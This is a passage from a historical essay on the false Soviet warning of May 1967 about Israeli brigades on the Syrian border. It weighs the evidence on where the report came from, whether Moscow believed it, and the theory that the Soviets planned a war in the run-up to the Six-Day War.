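The Americans did not rule out an Israeli attack. In an early message to Eshkol, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*, Johnson urged him "in the strongest terms" to avoid any action that would add to the violence and tension, and said he could not accept responsibility for the results of actions on which Israel had not consulted the United States. He would hardly have written this if he had been sure that Israel would do nothing. But American officials could worry about a raid without believing that Israel had an army on the Syrian border.

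A formal American statement reached Cairo only on 23 May. Parker describes a note, dated the day before, in which the United States said it had no reason to believe that any party to the armistice agreements was planning aggression. The same note went to Israel, Syria and four other Arab governments. By the time Egypt received it, Nasser had already closed the Strait of Tiran, where the United States also asked him in the note to respect free navigation. The reassurance was general and included no count of Israeli brigades that Egyptian officers could compare with their own information.

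Egypt might not have believed a more detailed American denial either. Parker recalled that American credibility in Cairo was at an all-time low. In Syria the distrust went further, and a denial might have been seen as part of a plot between the United States and Israel. After a State Department official asked Syria to stop guerrillas from entering Israel, the Syrian chargé d'affaires in Washington, Galeb Kayali, told reporters that Israel was preparing a new attack. He said this could not happen without the "knowledge and blessing" of the United States, according to JTA's *Syria Rejects U.S. Appeal to Halt Infiltration of Saboteurs into Israel*.

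### Why Israel's word was not enough

Israel would have denied the report whether or not it was true, so Egypt could learn very little from the denial alone. Israel's conduct in June shows that caution about its statements was reasonable. Parker records that its ambassador assured Johnson that Israel would hold its fire for another week. Israel attacked before the week was over. In a speech on 19 June, Eban correctly denied the build-up against Syria, but he also said that Egyptian forces had moved against Israel by air and land on the morning of 5 June, when in fact Israel had struck first.

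The offers of inspection deserved more weight than the denials, because a government with forty thousand men hidden near the border would have taken a serious risk by inviting UN observers or a Soviet ambassador to look for them. Egypt also did not have to rely on Israel, the UN or the United States for information. Its own chief of staff, General Fawzi, returned from Syria on 15 May and told Amer that there was no sign of the Israeli concentrations.

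## Why did the report sound plausible?

The Soviet warning falsely claimed that Israel had massed ten or more brigades to invade Syria. It also claimed that Israel would soon attack Syria in some form, which many well-informed people expected too in the second week of May. Parker writes that Western correspondents in Israel thought a strike was coming sooner or later unless Syria stopped guerrillas from crossing the border, which its leaders seemed politically unable to do. Judging by public statements from officials on both sides, the only open questions were when Israel would strike and how hard.

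The defence treaty with Syria allowed Nasser to stay out if Israel carried out a raid, but not if it invaded. Newspapers had reported signs that Israel might carry out a raid. These signs were poor evidence that an army was on the border, but someone who already expected an attack could easily take the report of the brigades as confirmation.

### What Israeli leaders said

After the highway bombing of 8 May, Eshkol said that Israel would choose when, where and how to answer further attacks, according to Reich. The CIA study dates a sharper warning to 12 May. An essay in the Jewish Virtual Library quotes Eshkol as saying that "the last 14 incidents" might lead Israel to take measures "no less harsh than those taken on April 7th", which implied another day of air strikes.

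Eshkol had set a higher threshold for retaliation in an interview with the newspaper *Maariv*. JTA's *Eshkol Warns Arabs of Immediate Retaliation for Shelling of Israeli Settlements* reported him as saying that Israel could not react to every mine, but would respond at once if the Syrians shelled its villages. The interview took place after the April air battle and probably before the May warning. If so, Israel had lowered its threshold from shelling to sabotage, and Syria had good reason to be nervous.

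Accounts of what Rabin said differ. According to the Jewish Virtual Library essay, he told an interviewer that the authorities in Damascus were behind the terrorists, and hinted that Israel's actions were meant to bring about a change of regime. Eshkol rebuked him for it. *The war Israel planned*, a 2017 essay by Moshé Machover in a British socialist weekly, makes the much stronger claim that Rabin threatened on 12 May to occupy Damascus and overthrow the government. Neither essay quotes Rabin speaking of occupying the city.

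The talk of taking Damascus may have come from someone other than Rabin. On 11 May, by Machover's account, the United Press news agency quoted an unnamed senior Israeli source as saying that Israel would take limited but forceful action "designed to overthrow the Damascus regime" if the attacks did not stop. Histories of the war generally identify the source as General Aharon Yariv, the head of Israeli military intelligence, who was briefing foreign correspondents anonymously. By those accounts, Yariv described a range of possible responses and mentioned an invasion and the capture of Damascus only as the most extreme. The agency's version made the fall of the regime the purpose of a "limited" action, though nobody could count on a limited strike to bring down a government. Many people assumed that the unnamed source was Rabin, so readers could easily have confused the briefing with his interview.

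Eshkol's warning and the agency story both made Israeli action conditional on continued guerrilla attacks. Israel made the same point in its letters to the Security Council, summarised in the United Nations yearbook for 1967, arguing that its leaders' statements clearly referred to countermeasures against Syrian aggression. Arab accounts of the warnings dropped this condition. The historian Michael Oren writes in *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?* that the Arab media repeated and amplified the Israeli warnings. In his battle order of 14 May, Amer presented the overthrow of the Syrian government as Israel's settled aim, and on 22 May Nasser spoke of a decision that Israel had already made. Syria similarly argued in a United Nations letter of 15 May that Israel's language, accusations and pretexts all showed that "another Suez is in the making".

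In his United Nations report of 19 May, U Thant wrote that warlike talk was more or less routine on both sides, but that in recent weeks reports from Israel had attributed to high officials statements "so threatening as to be particularly inflammatory". He said these statements could only raise tension across the border, but was careful not to confirm that the officials had made them. Although he rejected the story about the troops in the same report, he accepted that Syria had been hearing alarming things from Israel.

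Later in the report he wrote that no government in the region would deliberately start an offensive unless it became convinced, "rightly or wrongly", that it was under threat. If he was right, a garbled quotation could do as much damage as an accurate one.

American diplomats feared an Israeli raid before they knew of any Soviet warning. On 9 May the State Department told its embassy in Tel Aviv to counsel restraint, and the next day an official in Washington urged the Israelis to seek alternatives to a military reprisal. On the evening of the 11th the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, called on Assistant Secretary of State Lucius Battle. The American record of their talk, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1967), shows why Israel was losing patience. Nobody had been hurt in the recent attacks, but guerrillas were now mining main roads and reaching areas that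 had been quiet, and Harman said the signs pointed definitely to the Syrian army. He declined to speculate about Israel's response, but said he hoped Syria was under no illusion that using terrorism would protect it from retaliation.

According to a U.S. State Department circular, Washington knew by 15 May of the "state of alarm in Damascus" and feared that one more guerrilla attack could start the fighting. The circular does not mention an Israeli invasion force.

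### Had the Israeli cabinet approved a strike?

According to some histories of the war, Israeli ministers agreed in early May to allow a limited strike on Syria if the public warnings failed. Machover quotes what looks like direct evidence, the minutes of a cabinet meeting on 10 May at which Eshkol said that Israel had to find "an important target, even one that is far from the border", so that hitting it would damage Syria's prestige. According to the minutes, what followed "is not recorded".

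Machover is a hostile critic of Israeli policy and took the quotation from an Israeli newspaper blog, but it is specific and fits what Eshkol was saying in public. It shows that he wanted a strike, or at least wanted his ministers to consider one. Because of the gap in the minutes, it is unclear whether they approved it. Striking a single target deep inside Syria would also have required aircraft or a raiding party, not eleven brigades.

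Many of Israel's generals wanted a major clash with Syria. They hoped it would force Syria to abandon the guerrillas, as the 1956 campaign had stopped raids from Gaza, and some thought it might bring down the regime. The ministers were more cautious. The historian Yaacov Lozowick, writing in Tablet magazine, describes transcripts of the security cabinet, the committee of ministers that supervised the army. On 12 January the army asked for permission to use aircraft against Syrian military targets even when they were not firing on Israeli villages. The interior minister, Moshe Haim Shapira, objected that this could lead to war, and said it was "better to be on high alert than at war". He and the health minister, Yisrael Barzilai, insisted on consulting their parties, which blocked the request.

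Two days after the air battle of 7 April, Barzilai complained that Israel seemed to have provoked it. On 11 April, Eshkol and Rabin asked for approval to farm about 150 acres of disputed land near Kibbutz Almagor. Farming it might have required air cover, and ministers balked in the committee that day and again in the full cabinet that evening. Zalman Aran, from Eshkol's own party, said that if Israel used the air force to protect those fields, it had to be ready for a wider campaign, and he asked for more time.

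Lozowick describes no decision in early May to strike Syria. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because he was condensing 935 pages into one article and his account of the debates jumps from 11 April to 14 May. The cabinet meeting of 16 May, the day before the earliest date in Semenov's warning, is better evidence against an imminent invasion. Eshkol reported on the Egyptian troop movements and briefly assured the ministers that the army was taking precautions. They then discussed a junior minister's visit to Poland and proposals for streamlining the civil service. The cabinet had previously argued at length over 150 acres, so it would hardly have ignored an imminent invasion of Syria.

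Machover concludes that Israel was preparing a major operation against Syria, and that the Soviet report was therefore not false. But he cites no call-up of reserves or brigade moving north, so his evidence supports only the claim that Israel was considering a strike. Israel was probably close to one by mid-May, whether or not the ministers had voted, and the Egyptian move into Sinai may have led it to hold back. If so, Nasser could say with some truth that he had protected Syria, though from a much smaller attack than the one he described.

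### The Rotem crisis of 1960

Egypt had received a very similar warning seven years earlier. In February 1960, when Egypt and Syria were still one state, farming disputes beside the Sea of Galilee had led to shelling, and Israeli troops had raided the Syrian village of Tawafiq. From about 15 February, reports reached Cairo that Israel was massing troops in Galilee, calling up reservists, closing the port of Haifa to civilian ships and recalling pilots from abroad, and that it would attack on the 22nd. These reports were mostly untrue and probably came from the Soviet Union. Israel had reinforced the north after the raid but had already begun to withdraw those troops.

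Nasser sent his army into Sinai in February 1960. The first units crossed the Suez Canal on the 17th, and two divisions followed in radio silence. By the 27th, six of Egypt's ten infantry brigades and all three of its armoured brigades were in place. Israel learned the size of the deployment only on the 24th, after an American tip-off. At that point it had 20 to 30 tanks in the south to face about 500 Egyptian tanks and tank destroyers. Rabin, then the army's chief of operations, wrote to the air force commander that Israel had been "caught with our pants down". The army rushed troops south under the code name Rotem, which gave the crisis its name.

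Both governments then let the crisis pass. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister at the time, refused a general mobilisation and called up about 7,000 reservists. He also kept the alert out of the newspapers and turned to diplomacy. Israel had sent nearly all of them home by 5 March, and the Egyptians began to leave Sinai four days later. The UN force stayed in place. The Egyptian press announced that the army had stopped an Israeli attack on Syria and called the outcome a brilliant victory.

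No attack came in 1960, but Nasser could not tell from that whether he had deterred Israel or reacted to a false report. Either way, Syria was safe and Egypt took the credit. Jamal Mat'lum, a retired Egyptian general who directed the army's centre for strategic studies, suggested in 1992 that the leadership in 1967 may have imagined another show of force that would end without war.

### The alarms of 1966 and 1967

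Soviet diplomacy also regularly included warnings of Israeli invasions. Soon after the 1956 war, according to JTA, TASS alleged that ten Israeli brigades had moved to the Syrian and Jordanian borders and that British and French troops were staying in Israel in Israeli uniform.

The Soviet note of October 1966 described an air attack followed by a ground advance deep into Syria, much like the attack Semenov described seven months later. UN investigators could not confirm the charge, which Fedorenko repeated at the United Nations two days after the note. Eshkol, who dismissed the allegation in his *Statement to the Knesset by Prime Minister Eshkol* (1966), also offered Syria a non-aggression pact. *Israel's Challenge To Syria* (1966), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described the offer as a choice between a pact and military retaliation.

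A month after the Soviet warning of October 1966, Israel retaliated, but against the Jordanian-held village of Samu rather than Syria. Anyone inclined to believe the warning could still point to this attack, though it was far smaller than an invasion. Moscow had also lost nothing by being wrong, and the false alarm may have helped it get the pact it wanted between Egypt and Syria.

The next alarm was genuine. On 15 January 1967 U Thant informed the Security Council that General Bull, the chief UN observer, had reported "a threatening military build-up on both sides" of the line between Israel and Syria. According to the UN yearbook, U Thant cabled the two governments, asking them to hold back their troops and to meet at once about the disputed fields. Those talks soon stalled, but no invasion followed. The January report also makes the UN finding of 19 May more convincing, because the observers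 who reported no build-up in May had reported one in January.

*Izvestiya* made its unfounded charge on 3 February, less than three weeks after U Thant's appeal, and may have been repeating old news of the January build-up. A few weeks before the article appeared, according to the CIA study, the Soviets had privately cautioned Syria against starting a war.

### What the alarms could teach Cairo

An Egyptian officer reviewing these cases in May 1967 could have concluded that such reports were easy to make and often wrong. Moscow had twice announced a nonexistent Israeli build-up in the previous eight months, without consequences. UN observers had confirmed only one build-up, and it had led to talks. Given that record, the sensible response to a new warning was to ask for the names of the Israeli units, aerial photographs or a new UN report before moving any troops.

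The events of 1960 pointed the other way. They suggested that Egypt could safely act on a warning without knowing whether it was true. From Cairo, the choice could have looked like this:

| | If Israel was about to invade Syria | If it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt sends its army into Sinai | Israel may hold back, and Egypt gets the credit | No invasion comes, and Egypt gets the credit anyway |
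| Egypt waits for proof | Israel invades, and Egypt must join the war late or abandon its ally | No invasion comes, but Arab rivals mock Egypt for doing nothing |

Sending the army looked better whether the report was true or false, so Egypt had little reason to spend time checking it. This reasoning assumed that Israel would respond to an Egyptian army in Sinai as mildly as it had in 1960. But after that crisis, Israel had decided that it could not tolerate another Egyptian build-up on its border, and had worked to improve its intelligence so that it would not be surprised again.

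The earlier move had also carried little political risk because Egypt made it quietly. Few people outside the two governments knew how large the deployment was, so Nasser could bring the troops home without seeming to retreat. In 1967 the army drove through Cairo in daylight, and the Arab public was soon watching to see what the army would do. Parker thinks Egypt could still have announced on 15 or 16 May that it had dissuaded Israel from attacking Syria, and called off the operation "with considerable credit".

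At first many Israelis also thought they were watching a repeat of 1960. On 17 May the ministers in the security cabinet assumed that the Egyptians were putting on a show, according to Tablet. Four days later, after the UN force had been withdrawn, both the hawkish Yisrael Galili and the dovish Shapira told their colleagues that Israel was facing war.

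## Where did the report come from, and did Moscow believe it?

Nobody has identified the person or document behind the report of 13 May. Soviet officials later said it was a real intelligence item that no one had evaluated. Other explanations trace it to an Israeli war plan, an Israeli rumour, a Syrian invention or a Soviet one. Whether Soviet leaders believed it is a separate question, because they could have fallen for a Syrian lie or knowingly misused a genuine Israeli document. Their conduct suggests they cared more about what the report would achieve than whether it was true.

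### An unchecked intelligence report

The officials Parker met in Moscow in 1990 told him they had not invented the report. They said it had been in their intelligence system, but nobody had evaluated it properly. Senior people had believed it because it fitted their preconceptions about Israel, and had passed it to the Egyptians as a friendly gesture. The officials denied any plot, saying Moscow had not wanted a crisis and would not have endangered the government in Cairo for the sake of one in Damascus that it considered irresponsible. Parker described their defence as one of "incompetence" and thought it at least as plausible as a conspiracy.

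Such a mistake is easy to imagine, because intelligence services collect many reports they cannot verify, such as an agent's gossip or a diplomat's dinner conversation. Ministers may take a rumour as fact if no analyst first asks how the source could know and whether anything else supports the report. Israeli leaders were openly threatening Syria that month, so Soviet officials could have picked up a rumour of invasion almost anywhere. Parker adds that people are especially likely to accept such a report in an authoritarian society, where nobody encourages open-minded inquiry.

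A recollection by Boris Syromyatnikov, a KGB counter-intelligence officer, supports him on this. Syromyatnikov said that in early 1967 he submitted an estimate that the Arabs would lose a war with Israel. He was the only dissenter, and his superiors shelved the paper as heresy. Ginor and Remez retell this in *Why Getting to the Bottom of the Story About the 6-Day War*, while arguing that Moscow planned the war. But the story also suggests that Soviet intelligence tended to reject unwelcome conclusions, and that a false report confirming official views would have met less resistance.

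Parker's witnesses were explaining a disaster for their country's allies, so they had reason to blame carelessness rather than deceit. Parker does not mention anyone showing him the report or naming its source. He could check one of their claims, that Egypt had not consulted them about its decisions in the crisis, and other testimony supported it, but that claim could be true even if the report was a lie.

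Calling the warning a "friendly gesture" also sounds too casual, since by Brezhnev's account the Politburo itself decided to send it. If the leadership took that much trouble, it could also have asked its embassy in Israel to look for signs of a call-up. Still, it was damaging for the officials to admit that their government had sent an unchecked report of an invasion to an ally with a large army. They could have kept insisting that the report was true, as Soviet spokesmen had in 1967.

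### An Israeli contingency plan

The political scientist Nadav Safran suggested in *From War to War* that the Soviets had obtained an Israeli plan for a large attack on Syria. In his version, which Parker summarises, they gave it to the Egyptians without revealing that it was a contingency plan, which Israel might never carry out. They hoped that Egypt would make a show of force and deter Israel.

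A plan would list the units and their assembly areas, which might explain why Nasser could give a brigade count and rough positions. Israel probably had such a plan. In August 1966 General Yariv, the head of Israeli military intelligence, told the general staff that Israel had the option of a broad confrontation with Syria that would undermine the Syrian government, according to *The Six Day War* (David Siman-Tov and Shmuel Even, 2018).

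But a contingency plan does not normally give dates for an attack, and Semenov gave the Egyptians a five-day period in which it would happen. Someone must have taken those dates from another source or made them up. Parker also mentions no copy of the plan and no witness who had seen it.

Jacques Derogy and Hesi Carmel, in *The Untold History of Israel*, identify the document as a plan that the Israeli officer Yuval Ne'eman drew up in 1957. They say that Sami Sharaf, director of intelligence in Nasser's office, was a KGB agent who helped convince the president that the document was genuine. Parker calls the claim about Sharaf "pretty farfetched", and the plan would have been ten years old by 1967.

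According to both books, the Soviets knowingly presented an old or hypothetical plan as a current one. They might instead have misread the plan as an order, in which case the report could have been the unevaluated item that Parker's witnesses described.

### A rumour from Israel

In the 1970 CIA study, Ekedahl raised the possibility that the Israelis had started the rumour themselves, hoping to alarm Moscow into making Syria stop its provocations. She noted that the Soviets may have used the report to frighten the Syrians into behaving better, and thought this supported an Israeli origin, presumably because Israel wanted the same result.

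That argument relies on who stood to gain, but Syria and the Soviet Union could also hope to gain from the report. Israel did want other governments to put pressure on Damascus. According to Siman-Tov and Even's summary of his press briefing on 11 May, Yariv said that one aim of a limited strike could be to get Egypt to make Syria stop supporting the guerrillas. But he was threatening to act if the attacks continued, whereas the Soviet report described an army already in place.

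Yariv's later remarks are evidence against the theory that Israel planted the report. In July 1967 he told a gathering of officers that he had seen information about Syria warning Egypt of Israeli troop concentrations. He and his staff "did not get excited", he said, because such things had happened before and he knew that Israel was not going to act. As head of military intelligence, he would probably have known about a planted rumour and watched anxiously for its effects. He could have been hiding an operation that had gone wrong, but there is no evidence of one. By Israel's count, which Ginor cites, Moscow had already given at least eight such warnings, so the Soviets hardly needed an Israeli rumour to prompt another.

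### A Syrian report

Syria had a motive to invent an invasion, since Egypt would not fight over anything less. In the theory Parker sets out, the Syrians provoked Israel, made up the troop concentrations and told the Soviets, who passed the story on to Egypt.

General Fawzi's trip to Damascus on 14 May gives this theory some support. He found no sign of the Israeli brigades, and he reported that the Syrian army was less alert than he would have expected if its commanders thought an attack was imminent. Yet Brezhnev later said that Syria had assured Moscow its forces were on full alert. The Syrians may have known the story was false because they had invented it, or they may have stopped believing Soviet alarms. Parker thought a Syrian deception possible but could not prove it.

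Ekedahl thought the report had apparently not originated with Syria, because the Soviets had given it to the Syrians. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a Syrian report could have gone to Moscow and come back with Soviet authority behind it. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it can make a single source look like two.

Syrian intelligence was producing reports on Israeli troop concentrations in the north before the Soviet warning. Guy Laron's *Playing with Fire* (2010) cites captured Syrian documents on these concentrations, covering 14 April to 3 June 1967. The documents make it reasonably possible that the Syrians made an honest mistake, because an officer watching the border after the April air battle could have taken ordinary movements for a build-up. They do not show that any such report reached Moscow.

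Yariv did not say when he saw the information about Syria's message to Egypt, but he mentioned it in his lecture just after talking about 11 and 12 May. If he saw it then, Syria was spreading the story before Semenov's warning on the 13th, though the Syrians may have been repeating what the Soviets had told them. A Syrian source would also not explain why the Soviets trusted the story. Their ambassador in Damascus, Anatoly Barkovsky, knew how unrealistic his contacts could be. One of them told him that the Syrians would fight like the Russian partisans of the Second World War and, when reminded that the border had no forests, said they would hide in the gardens.

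### A Soviet fabrication

Ginor argues that the Soviets knew the warning was false and that their leadership had approved it as part of a plan for war. Siman-Tov and Even also consider it deception, but follow Yariv in giving it a more limited purpose. Yariv believed that the Soviets had given up on stopping Syrian support for the guerrillas and turned to Egypt to put pressure on Israel and so save the government in Damascus, but then lost control.

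The best evidence for fabrication dates from May 1966, when the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* claimed that about a third of the Israeli army had gone straight from a parade in Haifa to the Syrian border. According to Ginor, one company of paratroops with a few supporting units held the whole line north of Lake Tiberias that summer. A mistake that large is hard to explain as bad counting. More likely, someone invented the movement or believed an absurd story.

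Ginor disputes the common view that the May 1967 warning was a routine charge that unexpectedly led to a crisis. She calls this speculation and argues that the earlier charges could equally have been meant to prepare for a confrontation. She is right that the repetition does not rule out a plan, but it does not prove one, because propagandists repeat old accusations out of habit as well as by design.

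According to a summary by Enterprise, a news service, of a *New York Times* article by the journalist Ronen Bergman, the Soviets decided in April 1967 to weaken Israel through "active measures", their term for covert political operations. By spreading false information, they hoped to make Egypt show its strength and to make both Egypt and Syria more dependent on Moscow. A decision in April could explain the May warning, but not the similar charges the Soviets had already been making for a year.

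Parker reproduces a CIA report, apparently of 9 June 1967, in which an unnamed "medium-level" Soviet official said that Moscow had encouraged Arab hostility to Israel to create another trouble spot for the United States besides Vietnam. Before releasing the report, the CIA blacked out nine lines evaluating the source and the information. A retired CIA official told Parker that the length of the evaluation suggested that someone had struggled to explain how such a person could know what the Kremlin was thinking. In any case, the Soviet official did not mention the troop concentrations, so the report is poor evidence about who invented them.

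The report may have been fabricated, but no order to write it has come to light, and nobody is known to have said they wrote it. Moscow's advice to inform the Security Council may be evidence against this, because a UN debate could have exposed the lie. But it is only weak evidence, since the false alarm of October 1966 had done Moscow no obvious harm.

### How the CIA reasoned in 1970

Ekedahl thought the Soviets had probably not believed the report, or had made it up. She had no document showing this and argued from their behaviour. They did not seem especially concerned to find out whether the report was true, and the defence pact that followed the October alarm had given them reason to think a false alarm could be useful.

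The Soviets also had a new reason to use such a report. Ekedahl wrote that after Eshkol's warning of 12 May, they might really have feared an Israeli reprisal against Syria. If Egypt openly committed itself to Syria's defence, Israel might hold back. Alternatively, the threat of invasion might frighten the Syrians into changing their policy.

She concluded that the Soviets had made an intelligence blunder if they believed the report, and had misjudged its effect if they did not. The Syrians did not become more restrained, and Nasser reacted far more aggressively than Moscow expected or wanted.

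Some analysts at the agency disagreed with her and thought the Soviets had taken the report seriously. The offices that reviewed her study accepted its main conclusions, but not every judgement in it. Her evidence leaves room for doubt. The failure to check the report could also be a sign of belief, since people who are already sure of something often don't check it. The October alarm may have taught the Soviets that false reports were useful, but only if they knew that alarm was false.

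Ekedahl was more convincing when she distinguished fear of an attack from belief in the brigades. A Soviet official could expect Israel to strike Syria, doubt that eleven brigades were on the border, and still cite the brigades to make Egypt take the danger seriously. People who argue over whether Moscow "believed the report" often treat these two beliefs as one.

### Passing on a report without caring whether it is true

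People may pass on a false report because it is useful, without having formed a view on whether it is true. A Soviet official in May 1967 could have reasoned that if Israel was massing troops, Egypt had to know, and that if it was not, the warning would still bring Egypt to Syria's side and might deter a smaller strike. He would send the report in either case. Checking it would take time and might deprive him of a useful argument.

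Egypt was in much the same position when the warning arrived, so the report passed through two governments that had reason to act on it and little reason to check it.

| State of mind | What the sender thinks | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The report is true | Parker's witnesses said so, and many people expected an Israeli strike | Moscow repeated the charge after UN observers had contradicted it |
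| Indifference | The report may be false, but it will help | The Soviets showed little interest in checking it | They may have checked it in secret, or felt too sure to check |
| Disinformation | The report is false | Soviet newspapers had printed absurd versions of the charge in 1966 | No order or author has come to light |

What the Soviets did after 13 May helps to choose between these explanations. Soviet officials were still defending the accusation in public ten days after U Thant's report of 19 May. A government that had passed on a mistaken report in good faith could have used those days to tell Egypt that it had been wrong. In private, however, according to Ekedahl, Soviet officials tried in late May to convince the Arabs that Israel was not going to attack. She took this to refer to the original story about Syria.

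By the end of May, then, Moscow's public statements were a poor guide to what it believed. This does not prove that it was equally careless about the truth on the 13th, since Soviet leaders may have believed the report at first and then found it embarrassing to withdraw. But their earlier record also suggests carelessness, because they repeated the charge in February despite the failed UN check of October 1966.

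Indifference to whether the report was true best explains the whole sequence of events, and it requires neither a secret plan nor an unlikely run of honest mistakes. Not everyone involved had to be indifferent. An agent could have invented the story, an analyst could have filed it without checking, and Semenov could have believed what he told the Egyptians. Some Politburo members may have believed the report, while others merely thought it useful.

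### Newer research and the missing files

Since the 1990s, historians of Soviet policy have learned more about what Moscow wanted than about where the report came from. They disagree about Brezhnev's June 1967 speech. Ginor read it as evidence that the Soviets had knowingly misinformed Egypt, while Bar-Noi, in *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War*, saw miscalculation, as the Wilson Center notes. Brezhnev did not reveal the source of the information, and Bar-Noi found his tone apologetic.

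*The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War*, a collection edited by Yaacov Ro'i and Boris Morozov, argues that Moscow did not intend to start a war and was mainly concerned with its standing as a Cold War power. Laron likewise describes Soviet leaders as wary of war between Israel and Syria and trying, sometimes clumsily, to prevent it. Elbahtimy calls the warning faulty intelligence, and the Egyptian records he used show Soviet leaders urging caution in late May. These findings make a plot to start a war less likely, but they do not show that the warning was honest, because a government trying to prevent a war can also lie, especially if it thinks a false alarm will deter an attack.

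Some Soviet papers are available, including a published record, cited by Laron, of a conversation between Gromyko and Sadat on 13 May. It places Gromyko, the foreign minister, among the officials who met Sadat around the time of the warning. To settle the dispute about the source, historians would still need the original intelligence item, the analysts' comments on it and any instruction to send it to Cairo. If the leaders read an assessment that found no Israeli build-up and then sent the warning, that would point to disinformation.

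Those papers may no longer exist. Oren, who visited the Soviet archives, said that little had been declassified, and Ginor and Remez write that nobody was allowed to take notes at Politburo sessions. When Syromyatnikov asked for his old memorandum in 2000, the archive of the FSB, the KGB's Russian successor, replied that it did not have it and that a number of files from 1967 "were destroyed in 1978". Ginor and Remez argue that historians must therefore rely more on memoirs and participants' testimony. The archive's reply does not show whether the file behind the warning of 13 May was among those destroyed.

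## Did Moscow want a war?

Moscow probably did not want a war. In May 1967 Soviet leaders wanted Egypt to stand up for Syria and Israel to worry that it would, and they accepted a good deal of tension to achieve this. After Egypt closed the Strait of Tiran, they privately told the Egyptians to be satisfied with what they had gained, and they warned Israel not to attack. But some researchers believe that Moscow set out to start a war and meant to fight in it.

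### The case for a planned war

The best-known version comes from Isabella Ginor and her husband, Gideon Remez, a former Israeli radio journalist. Ginor published it in 2003, and the couple enlarged it in a 2007 book, *Foxbats over Dimona*. "Foxbat" was NATO's name for the MiG-25, then an experimental Soviet aircraft, and Dimona is the site of Israel's nuclear reactor in the Negev desert. The argument, as summarised by Ginor and Remez, in *New evidence of the USSR involvement in the Six Day War*, and by a reviewer, Behrens (2008), in *Exploring the Six Day War's Soviet Angle*, goes like this:

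1. In late 1965 Moscow learned, through the head of Israel's Communist Party, that Israel intended to build an atomic bomb. It decided to stop this.
2. In November 1966 Marshal Andrei Grechko, soon to be Soviet defence minister, agreed a plan with Amer in Moscow. Egypt would send its army into Sinai, expel the UN force and close the Strait of Tiran.
3. The false warning of May 1967 was the signal to begin.
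4. Egypt's moves would provoke Israel into striking first, and the world would condemn Israel as the aggressor.
5. Soviet bombers painted in Egyptian colours would then destroy the reactor, and a small Soviet force would land on the Israeli coast while the Arab armies counter-attacked.
6. Israel's air strike on 5 June wrecked Egypt's air force and airfields within hours, so Moscow dropped the plan and afterwards covered it up.

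In her 2003 article, Ginor suggested several motives for Moscow: to strike a blow at the United States while it was busy in Vietnam, to push Israel back towards the borders of the 1947 partition plan, and to have a triumph in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution in November 1967. The article also described Dimona as a likely target. By 2008, stopping the Israeli nuclear bomb had become "a central motive" in the theory. Behrens objects that the book never explains why Moscow feared that bomb enough to risk a war with the United States.

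Ginor quotes a remark that makes the nuclear motive harder to believe. According to the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky, Gromyko told his staff fourteen years after the war that Soviet leaders had not known in 1967 that Egypt planned to bomb the Dimona reactor. If they had known, he said, they would not have talked Nasser out of striking first. Ginor doubts that they were unaware, because another Soviet diplomat, Pavel Akopov, recalled Badran telling Kosygin what the targets were. She could also answer that an Egyptian first strike would have spoiled the plan to brand Israel the aggressor. But Gromyko did not give that as the reason for restraining Nasser, and he described a missed chance to destroy the reactor, which does not fit the claim that Moscow had spent a year and a half arranging one.

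### Veterans, ships and aircraft

Most of the evidence for the plan comes from what Soviet veterans remembered decades later. In an interview carried by History News Network, Ginor said she began her research after finding a story in a Ukrainian newspaper by a former naval officer, who claimed he was supposed to take part in a landing in Israel. Other veterans told her that ships' captains received their orders orally and formed landing parties from their own crews. Soviet interpreters waited in Alexandria to go ashore with the landing parties and talk to Arabs living in Israel.

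Aleksandr Kislov, a Russian scholar who was stationed in the Middle East in 1967, added that the ships carried trained marines. He confirms that the force Ginor describes existed but disputes Ginor's account of the plan, saying Moscow would have used the marines only "in dire necessity to stop Israeli aggression".

General Vasili Reshetnikov, who commanded a corps of strategic bombers, said in an interview for a television documentary that his crews received targets in Israel, moved to airfields in the south of the Soviet Union and hurriedly painted Egyptian markings on their aircraft. He said he was then told to wait. Ginor dates these orders to Sunday 4 June, the day before Israel attacked. If she is right, Moscow was preparing to bomb Israel before the war had begun. But Reshetnikov was speaking about thirty years later, and he or his interviewers could have confused that weekend with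 the next one, when the Soviet Union openly threatened to intervene to save Syria. Yevgeny Pyrlin, a Soviet foreign ministry official, said that Moscow ordered its forces to be ready for an invasion but never ordered an attack.

One of the most alarming stories came from a former crewman of a Soviet nuclear submarine, who told an Israeli newspaper in 1992 that his boat had orders to fire nuclear missiles at Israel if Israel used nuclear weapons first. Ginor reports in a footnote that when she contacted him ten years later, he said the reporter had misunderstood him.

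The naval build-up is better documented. By 1 June the Soviet squadron in the Mediterranean had 40 warships and submarines and was on battle alert. The head of Israeli signals intelligence told Ginor that his unit had tracked 43 Soviet vessels. The ships could have been there to join a war, but they could also have been there to watch the American Sixth Fleet or to discourage an Israeli attack, so the build-up does not show that Moscow had decided to fight.

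Ginor also cites a remark Brezhnev made to the East German and Polish leaders in April 1967, as their interpreter Erwin Weit remembered it. Brezhnev said a "decisive blow" was about to fall on American interests in the Middle East, even if it meant sacrificing Nasser. Sean Singer, reviewing the book for The Washington Times (2007), pointed out that the remark counts against her argument, because the Soviets would have had little reason to expect to lose Nasser if they were about to intervene in force on Egypt's side.

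### The flights over Dimona

On 17 and 26 May, aircraft from Egypt photographed the Dimona reactor, and Israel failed to shoot them down. Ginor and Remez argue that at least some were MiG-25s, which only Soviet pilots could have flown. The historian Benny Morris, in a review titled *1967*, finds this argument persuasive but calls the rest of their evidence "very flimsy".

Behrens does not accept Ginor and Remez's claim that the intruders were secret Soviet prototypes. Earlier writers attributed the flights to Egyptian MiG-21s, and he says the height and speed that Ginor and Remez give were within a MiG-21's range. Israel's Mirage fighters performed about as well as the MiG-21 and had only a few minutes to intercept one. An Iraqi pilot had also defected to Israel with a MiG-21 the year before, which gave Moscow a reason not to risk a secret prototype there.

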